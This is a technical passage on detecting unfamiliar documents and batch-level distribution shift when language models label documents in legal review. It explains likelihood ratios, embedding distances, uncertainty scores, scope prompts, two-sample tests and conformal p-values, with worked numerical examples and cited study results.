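Comparing a document's likelihood under two models works better than using one. Suppose a document x comes from either the in-distribution population, where it has probability p_in(x), or some other population, where it has probability p_out(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging documents when the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) passes a threshold catches at least as many OOD documents as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Relying on low likelihood alone is equivalent to treating p_out(x) as the same for every text, as if unfamiliar documents were random strings of characters.

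The difficulty is that nobody knows either probability. A firm can approximate p_in by fine-tuning a language model on its reference documents. For p_out, Zhang and colleagues use the base model, the same model before fine-tuning, on the grounds that an unfamiliar document will usually still be ordinary human language. If θ stands for the base model and θ′ for the fine-tuned one, the score is S(x) = p_θ(x)/p_θ′(x), or in logarithms

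log S(x) = Σₜ [log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_θ′(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)].

A rare surname in a document lowers its probability under both models by about the same amount, so the effect largely cancels out. Suppose an ordinary email has a log-likelihood of −200 under the base model and −150 under the fine-tuned one. Its score is the difference, −50, which marks it as familiar. A short insurance policy with log-likelihoods of −80 and −85 scores +5. Raw likelihood would have ranked the policy as more familiar than the email. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is a similar comparison. If the vectors in each population follow a normal distribution, RMD is twice the log of the ratio of the background density to the in-distribution density, plus a constant.

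On the newsgroup posts and film reviews, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000. A test closer to document review used the public collection of Enron emails to measure spam detection without prior examples of spam. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for raw likelihood.

The ratio did worse than raw likelihood on spam text messages, scoring 0.866 against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which make the messages unlike the ordinary language that the base model represents. Garbled text from a poor scan might cause the same problem.

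### A legal test with a reversed result

The same study includes one of the few detector tests on legal text. The test used law-chat, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on legal material. The in-distribution questions came from CaseHOLD, a dataset about what American court decisions held. The OOD questions came from three general datasets: SQuAD 2.0, based on Wikipedia articles; BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions; and PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question, then computed the ratio for different parts of the exchange.

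| Text scored (AUROC) | SQuAD 2.0 | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.246 | 0.387 | 0.924 |
| Answer alone | 0.908 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Question and answer together | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.854 |
| Answer, given the question | 0.392 | 0.131 | 0.005 |

Scoring the question alone against SQuAD 2.0 did worse than chance. In about three pairs out of four, the ratio ranked the legal question as more unusual than the Wikipedia one, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues observe that questions are often too short to be informative, but a lack of information would produce an AUROC near 0.5.

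Length may explain the reversal. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, and fine-tuning a model to answer questions can make it slightly worse than its base at predicting plain text, including legal text. Suppose the fine-tuned model's log-probability is lower than the base model's by an average of 0.05 per token on a 200-token legal question from CaseHOLD, and by 0.2 per token on a 12-token Wikipedia question from SQuAD. The legal question then scores 10 and the Wikipedia question 2.4, although the drop per token is larger on the Wikipedia question. The study did not test this explanation. Dividing each score by the number of tokens would be a simple check.

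The generated answer worked much better. Zhang and colleagues reason that a fine-tuned model gives sensible answers to familiar questions and odd answers to unfamiliar ones. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, and it calculated a percentage of states.

However, a poor fit between question and answer can't be the whole explanation, because scoring the answer given the question brought the AUROC back down to 0.39. The fine-tuned model assigns a high probability to an odd answer and the base model assigns a low one, which lowers the ratio and makes the question look familiar. The useful signal was probably in the answer's own wording, since replies to legal questions would tend to contain legal phrases that the fine-tuned model predicts much better than the base model does.

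The best text to score also varied by field. For a medical model tested against SQuAD 2.0, scoring the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.90, and scoring the answer alone gave 0.79. A firm would therefore have to test which text to score, which requires examples of unfamiliar documents. The legal comparison was also easy, since a keyword search could separate most court decisions from Wikipedia questions, yet the best score still had an FPR95 of 37%. The test does not show whether the ratio could separate a lease from a supply agreement.

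### Documents with a layout

For business documents, the position of words on the page can matter as much as the words. In *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Gu, Ming and colleagues (2023) went back to the tobacco scans that Larson and colleagues had used. They treated 12 of the 16 categories as in-distribution and held out letters, forms, scientific reports and presentations as OOD. They also tested receipts and scientific posters from other sources.

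The detector measured nearest-neighbour distance with k = 10. Its AUROC on the held-out categories was 0.880 with RoBERTa, a small language model that receives only the text. It was 0.940 with LayoutLM, which also receives each word's position, and 0.941 with LayoutLMv3, which receives the page image as well. Most of the gain seems to have come from word positions and very little from the image, though the models differ in other ways too. Distance did far better than the model's confidence in its chosen category, which had an AUROC of only 0.682 with LayoutLMv3.

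All of these models had been fine-tuned on the 12 familiar categories. Without fine-tuning, the text-only and image-only models had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.63 on the held-out categories, which is little better than guessing. They did much better on posters, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.96, because posters look different from tobacco-company papers.

A firm that fine-tunes a detector on labelled document types may therefore notice a new type that it would otherwise miss. But in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) concluded that fine-tuning makes detection worse for text in general.

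The two findings may be compatible. Fine-tuning strengthens the features that separate the training labels, which helps when unfamiliar documents differ in those features. It can also weaken features that the labels don't depend on, such as a document's language or source. A detector fine-tuned to separate invoices from memos might then get worse at detecting that an invoice is in Polish. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* evaluated eight detectors for text and found that existing methods are not sensitive enough to catch every kind of shift.

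### What happens to long documents

Averaging a document's token vectors can hide the part that is unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per document. Familiar documents have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar documents have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can distinguish them.

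Their detector replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens that best match a learned direction w. If w = (1, 1), its dot products with the familiar tokens are 2 and −2, and its dot products with the unfamiliar tokens are both 0. If the larger value gets nearly all the weight, the familiar document scores close to 2 and the unfamiliar one scores 0. The detector learns many such directions from in-distribution documents, then adds up the squared differences between a new document and the reference collection. If all tokens have equal weight and there are as many directions as coordinates, the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

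Hofmann and colleagues tested it on the same BBC summarising model. With the threshold set to accept 95% of BBC articles, their detector let through an average of 4.7% of the OOD texts, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method they tried. The largest gain was on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the share fell from 74% to 13%. On translation, the share of unfamiliar sentences let through fell only from 77% to 70%.

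The problem with averaging gets worse as documents get longer. Suppose a share f of a document's tokens comes from unfamiliar material whose average vector differs from the reference mean by Δ, while the rest average out to the reference mean. The document's vector then differs from the reference mean by fΔ, and its Mahalanobis score is f² × ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. One unfamiliar page therefore gives a ten-page contract 1/100 of the score the page would have on its own, and a fifty-page contract 1/2,500.

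Truncation has a larger effect. Many small models process at most the first 512 tokens, roughly the first page of a contract. Two agreements with the same opening page then get the same score, even if one has an unusual pricing schedule at the back.

Gu and colleagues compared RoBERTa, which accepts up to 512 tokens, with Longformer, which accepts up to 4,096. The longer limit did not improve detection, with an AUROC on the held-out categories of 0.880 for RoBERTa and 0.872 for Longformer. But most of the scans are single pages, so the experiment is weak evidence about long contracts.

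Splitting a document into passages and scoring each one avoids both problems. The firm has to split its reference documents in the same way, since a passage from the middle of a contract may look unusual when compared with whole contracts. It also has to choose how to combine the scores. Averaging them would again dilute the effect of an unusual passage. Taking the highest score keeps an unusual schedule visible, but gives long documents more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each familiar passage has a 5% chance of being flagged, and the passages are independent, a familiar document with 20 passages has a 64% chance of at least one flag. Setting the threshold using the highest scores of familiar documents of similar length would correct for this.

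Very short documents have the opposite problem, because an average over five tokens varies much more than one over five hundred. An email that says only "OK, thanks, will do" may look unusual even though the sample is full of such replies.

### What works with a closed tool

Most of these methods need the model's internal vectors or the probabilities it assigns to the document's tokens. A commercial review tool may return only a label and a rationale. A firm can still run a detector on a separate model that it controls, because the detector compares a new document with the tested documents, not with the reviewing model's training data.

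Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector of this kind, although they used it to find harmful prompts. The detector embeds each text with three openly available models. For each model, it computes four features from nearest neighbours, such as whether the text falls within the neighbourhood of any reference text and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. A simple statistical model is fitted to the resulting 12 numbers for acceptable texts and flags texts whose numbers differ.

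The researchers used a reference set of about 40,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful ones. On six collections of offensive or toxic text, the better version of the detector had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, it wrongly flagged between 2% and 19% of the safe ones. This is the reverse of the FPR95 convention in the 2026 summarising results. With 1,000 reference texts, about the size of a typical legal test sample, the AUROC was already close to 0.90.

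The safe and harmful texts came from different datasets, so the detector may partly have learned to tell social media posts from instructions to a chatbot. This is a weakness for content moderation, but it is closer to what a firm wants in document review, where the aim is to notice material from a new source. The detector did much worse when harmful prompts resembled ordinary ones. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to be hard to classify, the same version had an AUROC of 0.58.

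Two of the four features also depend on the other texts in the batch, because the detector measures how tightly the new texts cluster among themselves. A folder of 20,000 similar chat exports might therefore get different scores depending on whether the firm processed it alone or mixed it with emails.

| Detector | What it needs besides reference documents | Use with a closed review tool |
|---|---|---|
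| Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or cosine distance | One vector per document | Yes, with a separate embedding model |
| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities from a base model and a fine-tuned version | Only with a separate pair of models |
| Nearest neighbour with page layout | Word positions, and labelled documents for fine-tuning | Only with a separate document model and the original pages |
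| Attention pooling | A vector for every token, and training on the reference documents | Only with a separate model that exposes its internal vectors |
| Features from several embedding models | Three embedding models | Yes |

Running an embedding model on the firm's own computers also avoids sending client documents to another supplier. But the detector's scores don't change when the supplier replaces the reviewing model or a lawyer rewrites the prompt, so they can't be used to detect either change.

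## Can the model's own answers reveal one?

Scores taken from the reviewing model's own answers change with the model and the prompt, unlike those from a detector that runs on a separate model. However, answer-based scores measure uncertainty, which can be high for a familiar document and low for an unfamiliar one.

### The probabilities behind a label

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write. The softmax function turns logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

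pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If each label is a single token, a detector can take three scores from the labels' logits:

- maximum softmax probability: maxᵢ pᵢ
- entropy: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ
- energy: E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A low maximum probability, a high entropy or a high energy suggests an unusual document. Suppose the logits for "responsive", "marginal" and "not responsive" are 6, 2 and 1 for an email, and 1, −3 and −4 for a chat export. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both documents have a maximum probability of 0.976 and an entropy of 0.13. Only the energy differs, at −6.02 for the email and −1.02 for the chat. Log-probabilities don't preserve the overall size of the logits, so a firm can't compute the energy if an interface returns only log-probabilities.

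A high probability means only that one label fits better than the other available labels. The insurance policy in the due-diligence example can get a probability of 0.97 for "supply agreement" because "lease" and "employment contract" fit even worse.

*Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested these probabilities on contracts. Ten open models were given 123 contracts and 17 statements about each, and labelled each statement as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned. The study checked whether labels had higher log-probabilities when they were correct than when they were incorrect. Only the two smallest Gemma 4 models passed this check for all three labels in all three runs. The largest Gemma 4 model was the most accurate of the ten, with 81.2% of its labels correct, but it failed the check for every label. Passing shows only that there is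 a detectable difference between correct and incorrect labels, which may be too small to identify individual errors.

Part of the reason may be that most of the models wrote an explanation before the label. By the end of an explanation, the label is nearly settled, whether it is right or wrong. But the two models that passed also wrote their explanations first, so the order can't be the only reason.

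Results are similar for relevance labelling, a task close to responsiveness review. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) judge whether web passages answered a search query. On yes-or-no labels, each model assigned its chosen label an average probability above 95%, even when that label was wrong.

The models also compared pairs of passages in both orders, and in 24% to 45% of pairs they chose a different passage when the order changed. In about three-quarters of these contradictions, the probability was above 0.95 both times. Some models relied heavily on the words of the query. When Yu and colleagues put the query at the start of irrelevant passages, Gemma rated most of them perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected. An unfamiliar database export that repeats a product name on every line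 might get confident "responsive" labels in the same way.

### Stated confidence

A firm can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. The numbers are calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' answers consistent with one another, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration.

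Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful if wrong answers tend to get lower scores. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small commercial models scored students' work and stated their confidence. All three were less confident where human raters had disagreed, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku's average confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.833, while Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. If Claude Haiku's confidence scores followed normal distributions, they would separate disputed cases from unanimous ones with an AUROC of about 0.79.

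A firm could use its test sample to choose a confidence threshold below which a person checks the label. Like the error rates from the sample, that threshold may not hold for kinds of documents the sample lacks. For example, labels given with 90% confidence might be right 90% of the time for emails but only 60% of the time for chats, and a sample without chats would not show the difference.

The type of question also matters. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) compared four models on contract clauses and found that hallucination rates for claims about dates or periods differed by about 40 percentage points from those for claims about obligations or numbers. A single threshold chosen on all the extracted terms could therefore be too lax for some columns of a due-diligence table and too strict for others.

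### One decision, ten answers

Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a protocol covers documents about discounts to customers, and a chat message reads "same deal as last time for Leeds, keep it off the sheet". The firm runs the prompt ten times and gets "responsive" seven times, "marginal" twice and "not responsive" once.

The most common answer has an agreement rate of 0.7. The entropy of the ten labels is

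−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80,

compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 1.10 if the three labels were equally common. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. Even if all ten had returned "responsive", the model might return something else on up to about a quarter of further runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Free text needs another step, because two rationales can use different words for the same reason. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. Another model usually forms the groups by checking whether two answers imply each other. Suppose all ten labels for a second message are "responsive", but "deal" means a discount in five rationales, a longer payment period in three and a delivery arrangement in two. The labels have an entropy of 0, while the rationales have a semantic entropy of 1.03.

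That disagreement would be a reason to read the message. But runs may also disagree because a document is responsive for several good reasons and each run mentions a different one. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty scores rise when a question has many valid answers. The grouping can also be wrong in contract work, where a model may treat "30 days" and "one month" as equivalent even though they can set different deadlines.

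*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested two models on several datasets and found that agreement across samples was better calibrated than stated confidence or perplexity, and better at detecting mistakes. Repeated sampling is expensive, since ten runs on a million documents produce ten million answers. In *Why Confidence Scoring With LLMs Is Dangerous*, an undated article from the GPT-4 period, the review company Epiq says that averaging repeated scores would make them more stable but that ten runs per document would be impractical. Prices have changed since then, and a firm could lower the cost by repeating the prompt on only a random sample of each file type.

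Another version rewords the prompt between runs, for instance by replacing "discounts" with "reductions from list price". This can expose a label that depends on one word, which repeating the same prompt might miss. The firm measured its error rates on the original wording, so the reworded prompts can help it decide which documents to check but should not supply the final labels.

### Consistent errors and ambiguous emails

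Repeated runs reveal an error only if the model gives some probability to another answer. If the model gives "not responsive" a probability of 0.99 on every run, ten runs will all return it about 90% of the time. For example, employees may refer to a secret discount by a nickname that appears nowhere in the prompt. The model lacks that information on every run, so it can make the same mistake each time.

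In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on science and trivia questions. They took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy separated correct answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is close to guessing or worse. The definition almost guarantees a poor result, since answers that all agree have zero entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so repeated sampling would miss a larger share of their errors.

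Asking the model to check itself helped somewhat. In a method called P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is true, and the probability it assigns to the word "True" is the score. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75.

Checking answers against a second model may help more. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That figure comes from open questions with many possible wrong answers. When the only choices are "responsive" and "not responsive", two models that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer, so the models would share more errors.

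The opposite problem is that the model's answers can disagree on a familiar kind of email. If the question is whether an email "discusses a discount", the answers may split seven to three on "Let's settle the Leeds price by phone" because it could be read either way. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from ambiguous input aleatoric. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a study of medical questions, notes that the usual scores measure the total of the two and become much less reliable when questions are ambiguous.

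Ambiguity does not always raise a model's uncertainty, though. *Why Don't You Know?* found lower uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions than on questions that the models answered wrongly, because the models settled on one interpretation. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty predicts errors better when it is known whether a question is ambiguous. In document review, lawyers could get some of that information by marking the sample documents they disagreed on.

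Uncertainty is an even weaker sign of unfamiliarity when unfamiliar documents make up a small share of a large collection. In the collection of 980,000 ordinary documents and 20,000 chat exports, suppose repeated runs disagree on 10% of the ordinary documents and 15% of the chats. The firm would flag 98,000 ordinary documents and 3,000 chats. Chats would make up 3% of the flagged documents, hardly more than their 2% share of the collection. Checking the flagged documents may still correct many labels, but it would be an inefficient way to discover that the collection contains untested chats.

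### Hallucination detection with OOD methods

Choosing the next token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as labels, so methods from OOD detection can apply to each token. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, used this idea to find wrong answers. Their best method measures how far the model's last internal vector would have to move before a different token became the most likely one. For the top token a and an alternative b, the distance is approximately

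D = |(w_a − w_b)·z + (c_a − c_b)| / ‖w_a − w_b‖,

where z is the internal vector, and w and c are the weights and constants that the model uses to compute each token's logit. If z = (3, 1), the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constants are zero, the logits are 3 and 1 and the distance is 2/√2, or 1.41. The detector divides by the distance of z from an estimated average vector, then averages over the likeliest alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. A small result suggests a wrong answer.

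The main tests covered commonsense and mathematics questions. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Score (AUROC for wrong answers) | Commonsense | School mathematics | Algebra, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
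| Distance to the next token's region | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Semantic entropy did worse here than in the trivia tests, probably because a reasoning problem can be solved correctly in different ways. P(True)'s performance depended heavily on the model. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 0.68 to 0.73, while the distance score reached 0.72 to 0.78.

The method comes from OOD detection, but the experiment tested whether it could separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary benchmark questions, not whether it could find OOD inputs. The method also needs the model's internal vectors, and Liu and colleagues warn that its advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. A bare responsiveness label is that short, so the score would have to cover the rationale too.

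### Asking whether a document is in scope

A more direct approach is to describe the tested documents to the model and ask whether a new document fits the description. For the collection with the chats, the question might be "Is this an English-language email or office file from 2019 to 2024?" A current model should have little trouble recognising that a chat export is neither.

The model's answer depends on how the scope is described. If the description is "business communications", the model can correctly answer that a chat is in scope, even though the firm has never tested the model on chats. The model can't use other documents in the case to learn what the description leaves out, because a typical tool handles each document separately. An older help page, Relativity's *aiR for Review*, says that the model does not learn from previous documents and advises users to define acronyms and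 code words in the instructions.

Some properties are also hard to describe. The lawyers may not know that all their test files went through one scanning program, or that all the supply agreements came from one law firm's template. Reviewers can test the scope question by asking it about the test sample itself. Those documents are in-distribution by definition, so every "out of scope" answer is a false alarm. To estimate how many unfamiliar documents the model misses, reviewers need examples from outside the sample, such as files from another matter.

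The scope question should go in a separate prompt, because adding it to the review prompt would change the setup on which the firm measured its error rates. A "none of these" label would serve a similar purpose for a semantic shift, but the firm would have to retest the review prompt after adding it.

Evidence on asking a model directly comes from chatbots rather than document review. In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) compared several ways to identify requests that a chatbot could not or should not answer. One asked GPT-4 to classify each request. Another, the earlier detector COOD, scored only the request. Tint's own method, PROOD, scores the request together with the chatbot's response.

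| Method (F1) | Needs unavailable tools | Toxic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |
| COOD, request only | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
| PROOD, request and response | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |

F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But the categories were easier to describe than a law firm's test sample, because "needs live weather data" is a clearer rule than "resembles the documents we checked in March".

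PROOD starts from a written label such as "impossible to answer". A Llama 3 model generates 200 requests that match the label and 200 that do not, and then a response to each. The detector turns each request and response into vectors, joins them into one long vector Z, and fits one normal distribution to the matching examples and another to the rest. The score for a new pair is

Λ(Z) = log [p₊(Z) / p₋(Z)],

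where p₊ is the density under the matching distribution and p₋ the density under the other. As with the Mahalanobis distance, the covariance matrix has too many entries to estimate from so few examples. With the full matrix, F1 fell to zero. Tint therefore kept only each coordinate's variance and the covariance between matching coordinates of the request and the response.

Responses can help because a chatbot may reply to an odd request with a refusal or an apology, which is easier to recognise than the request. The study did not test the same statistical model on requests alone, so it is unclear how much the responses helped. A review tool that must return a label will seldom refuse, so its responses may reveal less. PROOD also needs a label for each kind of unfamiliar input, so a firm could use it to look for chats only if it had anticipated them. Replacing the generated "non-matching"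 examples with the firm's tested documents and their rationales would bring the method closer to document review, but the other distribution would still need unfamiliar examples.

### When the tool returns only a label and a rationale

Many of these signals are unavailable in a closed review tool.

| Signal | Can a firm use it? |
|---|---|
| Softmax probability, entropy or energy | No |
| Distance to the next token's region | No |
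| Stated confidence | Only if the tool accepts an extra question |
| Agreement across runs | Yes, by paying for repeated runs |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, with another model to group the rationales |
| Document and rationale scored together | Yes, with a separate embedding model |
| Scope question | Yes, in the tool if it allows one, or through another model |

The tone of a rationale is a poor substitute for a probability. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100. Any short, decisive answer without hedging scores near 100, and most rationales for routine documents fit that description. A firm statement that there is too little information to answer also scores near 100, so a rationale such as "the text is too garbled to classify" would count as confident, although it is one of the clearest warnings a tool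 could give. Searching the rationales for phrases like "garbled" or "appears incomplete" would be more useful.

According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, updated in September 2026, aiR Review gives each document a score from 0 to 4, and relevant documents also get a rationale, quotations and an argument against the prediction. The score measures relevance, not confidence, so a 1 can be a confident rejection or a mistake about an unfamiliar file. A score of 2, which means borderline relevance, is the closest to a sign of doubt. Scores can change between runs, usually by one level, so a firm can repeat the analysis to measure agreement. Users can also add their own questions and store the answers in separate fields, so they could ask whether a document is in scope.

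Until April 2026, a score of 0 meant that a document contained no useful information, such as a system file or random characters. In newer versions, 0 can also mean "highly not relevant", so an unreadable scan and an irrelevant email can get the same score. Relativity still flags some of the unreadable files. It gives documents with empty, very short or overlong text a score of −1 and an error message, and its separate summaries give documents with unintelligible text the topic "Poor Quality Content". The tool also returns an error when it can't find a quotation in the document's text, which happens more often with spreadsheets and PDF forms. A cluster of these errors in one folder may be the first sign of a file type that the test sample did not cover.

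## How can a shift in a whole batch of documents be detected?

A batch of documents can differ from the tested sample even if every document in it looks ordinary. Suppose 2% of the emails in the sample are complaints about late deliveries, compared with 30% in the mailbox of a new custodian who ran the warehouse. Each complaint closely resembles some email in the sample, so a detector that scores one document at a time is unlikely to flag it. But if the model labels complaints less accurately than other emails, its error rate will be higher on this mailbox than on the sample.

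*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to attempts to copy a commercial language model by sending it many queries. Each query is plausible by itself, so the detector compares a whole window of queries with normal traffic.

### Comparing old documents with new ones

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that two sets of documents come from the same population. It measures how different the sets are, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

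Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference using a vector for each document and a kernel, a function κ that gives the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is

MMD² = mean κ(old, old′) + mean κ(new, new′) − 2 × mean κ(old, new).

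If both sets come from the same population, the three means are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the means are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.41, which gives an MMD² of 0.04. To see whether 0.04 is large, the software pools the documents, repeatedly divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD² each time. If 3 of 999 random divisions give at least 0.04, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 999) = 0.004, where the added 1s count the real division.

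Another method is to train a classifier to tell old documents from new ones. The classifier learns from half of each set, then predicts which set each remaining document came from. With equal numbers of old and new documents, random guessing is right 50% of the time. On 1,000 remaining documents, the standard deviation of random guessing's accuracy is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a classifier accuracy of 55% is 3.2 standard deviations above random guessing.

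The documents that the classifier most confidently labels as new can show what has changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found that its training and test images differed, although researchers had assumed that both sets came from the same population. Many of the most distinctive images were sixes, which leaned slightly further to the right in the training set.

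Rabanser and colleagues also altered images deliberately and compared ways of detecting the change. The best method tested the probabilities that an existing image classifier gave to each label, rather than the images. With 1,000 images, it detected the shift 84% of the time when all of them were altered, but only 54% of the time when 10% were.

A firm with a closed review tool could run a cruder version of this test on the labels alone. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring language models' decisions, compares how often each label is predicted in each window of 50 items with its usual frequency. In a document review, a sudden fall in the share labelled "responsive" could mean that the model is missing responsive documents, or that the new custodian had little to do with the dispute.

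With text, getting the false-alarm rate right can be harder than detecting the shift. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, compared abstracts written by people with ones written by GPT-4. Their test counts how many reference texts have another reference text as their nearest neighbour, and a high count suggests the two sets differ. Most of the tests they tried could tell the two kinds of abstract apart with moderately large samples. However, the theoretical formula for their own test gave the wrong false-alarm rate on real text embeddings. Shuffling the texts between the two sets, as in the MMD example, brought the rate close to the intended 5%.

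### Turning a score into a p-value

A firm that already scores each document, for example by its distance from the reference documents, can use those scores to test a batch. Let s be a new document's score, with higher scores meaning more unusual, and let n be the number of reference documents. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

If the new document comes from the same population as the n reference documents, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (highest) to n + 1. The p-value is that rank divided by n + 1, so the probability that p is at or below a threshold t is ⌊(n + 1)t⌋/(n + 1), which is never more than t. Ties can only make p larger.

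With 999 reference documents, a threshold of 0.05 flags every document that scores above the 50th-highest reference score. The false-alarm rate is at most 5%, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how poor the detector is. A useless detector would also flag 5% of familiar documents, but it would catch only about 5% of unfamiliar ones.

The firm must not fit the detector to the same 999 documents, because their scores would then be too low and new documents would look unusual by comparison. The reference set should also contain no unfamiliar documents. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes this as a typical assumption. A few stray chat exports with high scores would raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss other chats.

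The 5% is an average over all the reference sets the firm might have drawn. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), the true rate for one set of 999 documents follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, so it usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

### When 180 documents look unusual instead of 100

Suppose the firm has 999 reference documents and receives 2,000 documents from a new custodian. If the new documents are in-distribution, about 100 should have a p-value at or below 0.05. The firm finds 180 that do. If the p-values were independent, the variance of the count would be 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 95 and its standard deviation about 10, so the excess of 80 would be about eight standard deviations.

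But all 2,000 p-values depend on the same reference documents. If the reference set happens to contain too few unusual documents, the threshold is too low and every new document is more likely to exceed it. Bates and colleagues prove that any two familiar documents' p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), here 1/1,001. The same correlation applies to whether each p-value is at or below 0.05. Each document shares it with 1,999 others, so the variance of the count is

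95 × (1 + 1,999/1,001) ≈ 285.

The standard deviation is therefore about 17, and the excess is about 4.7 standard deviations. That is still far too large to be due to chance, but the correction matters for smaller differences. A count of 120 would be two standard deviations above the expected count without the correction and only 1.2 with it. A firm that ignored the correction and aimed for false alarms on 5% of ordinary batches would get them on about 17%, according to Bates and colleagues' formula.

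A larger reference set helps. With 9,999 reference documents, the standard deviation would be about 11. The extra documents don't need labels, so nobody has to read them, but the firm does need to draw them at random from the same population as its labelled sample.

The count doesn't show which of the 180 documents are responsible, since an ordinary batch would also have about 100 with p-values this low. A firm can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the share of false alarms among flagged documents. For m documents and a target share α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, then flags the k documents with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that it keeps the average share of false alarms within the target even though the p-values are correlated. With 2,000 documents and a target of 10%, flagging everything at or below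 0.05 would require 1,000 such documents, and this batch has only 180. Because the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, the procedure flags either nothing or at least 20 documents, so it can miss a handful of very strange ones.

The calculation also assumes that the 2,000 documents are independent draws, but documents in one person's mailbox are often related. One unusual newsletter that arrived 80 times could account for the whole excess. Removing duplicates would fix that, but one person's files are still not a random sample of a company's documents. The firm could measure how much custodians normally differ by testing each original custodian against the others. If the share of documents with p-values at or below 0.05 ranges from 2% to 11% across those custodians, the new custodian's 9% is within the normal range.

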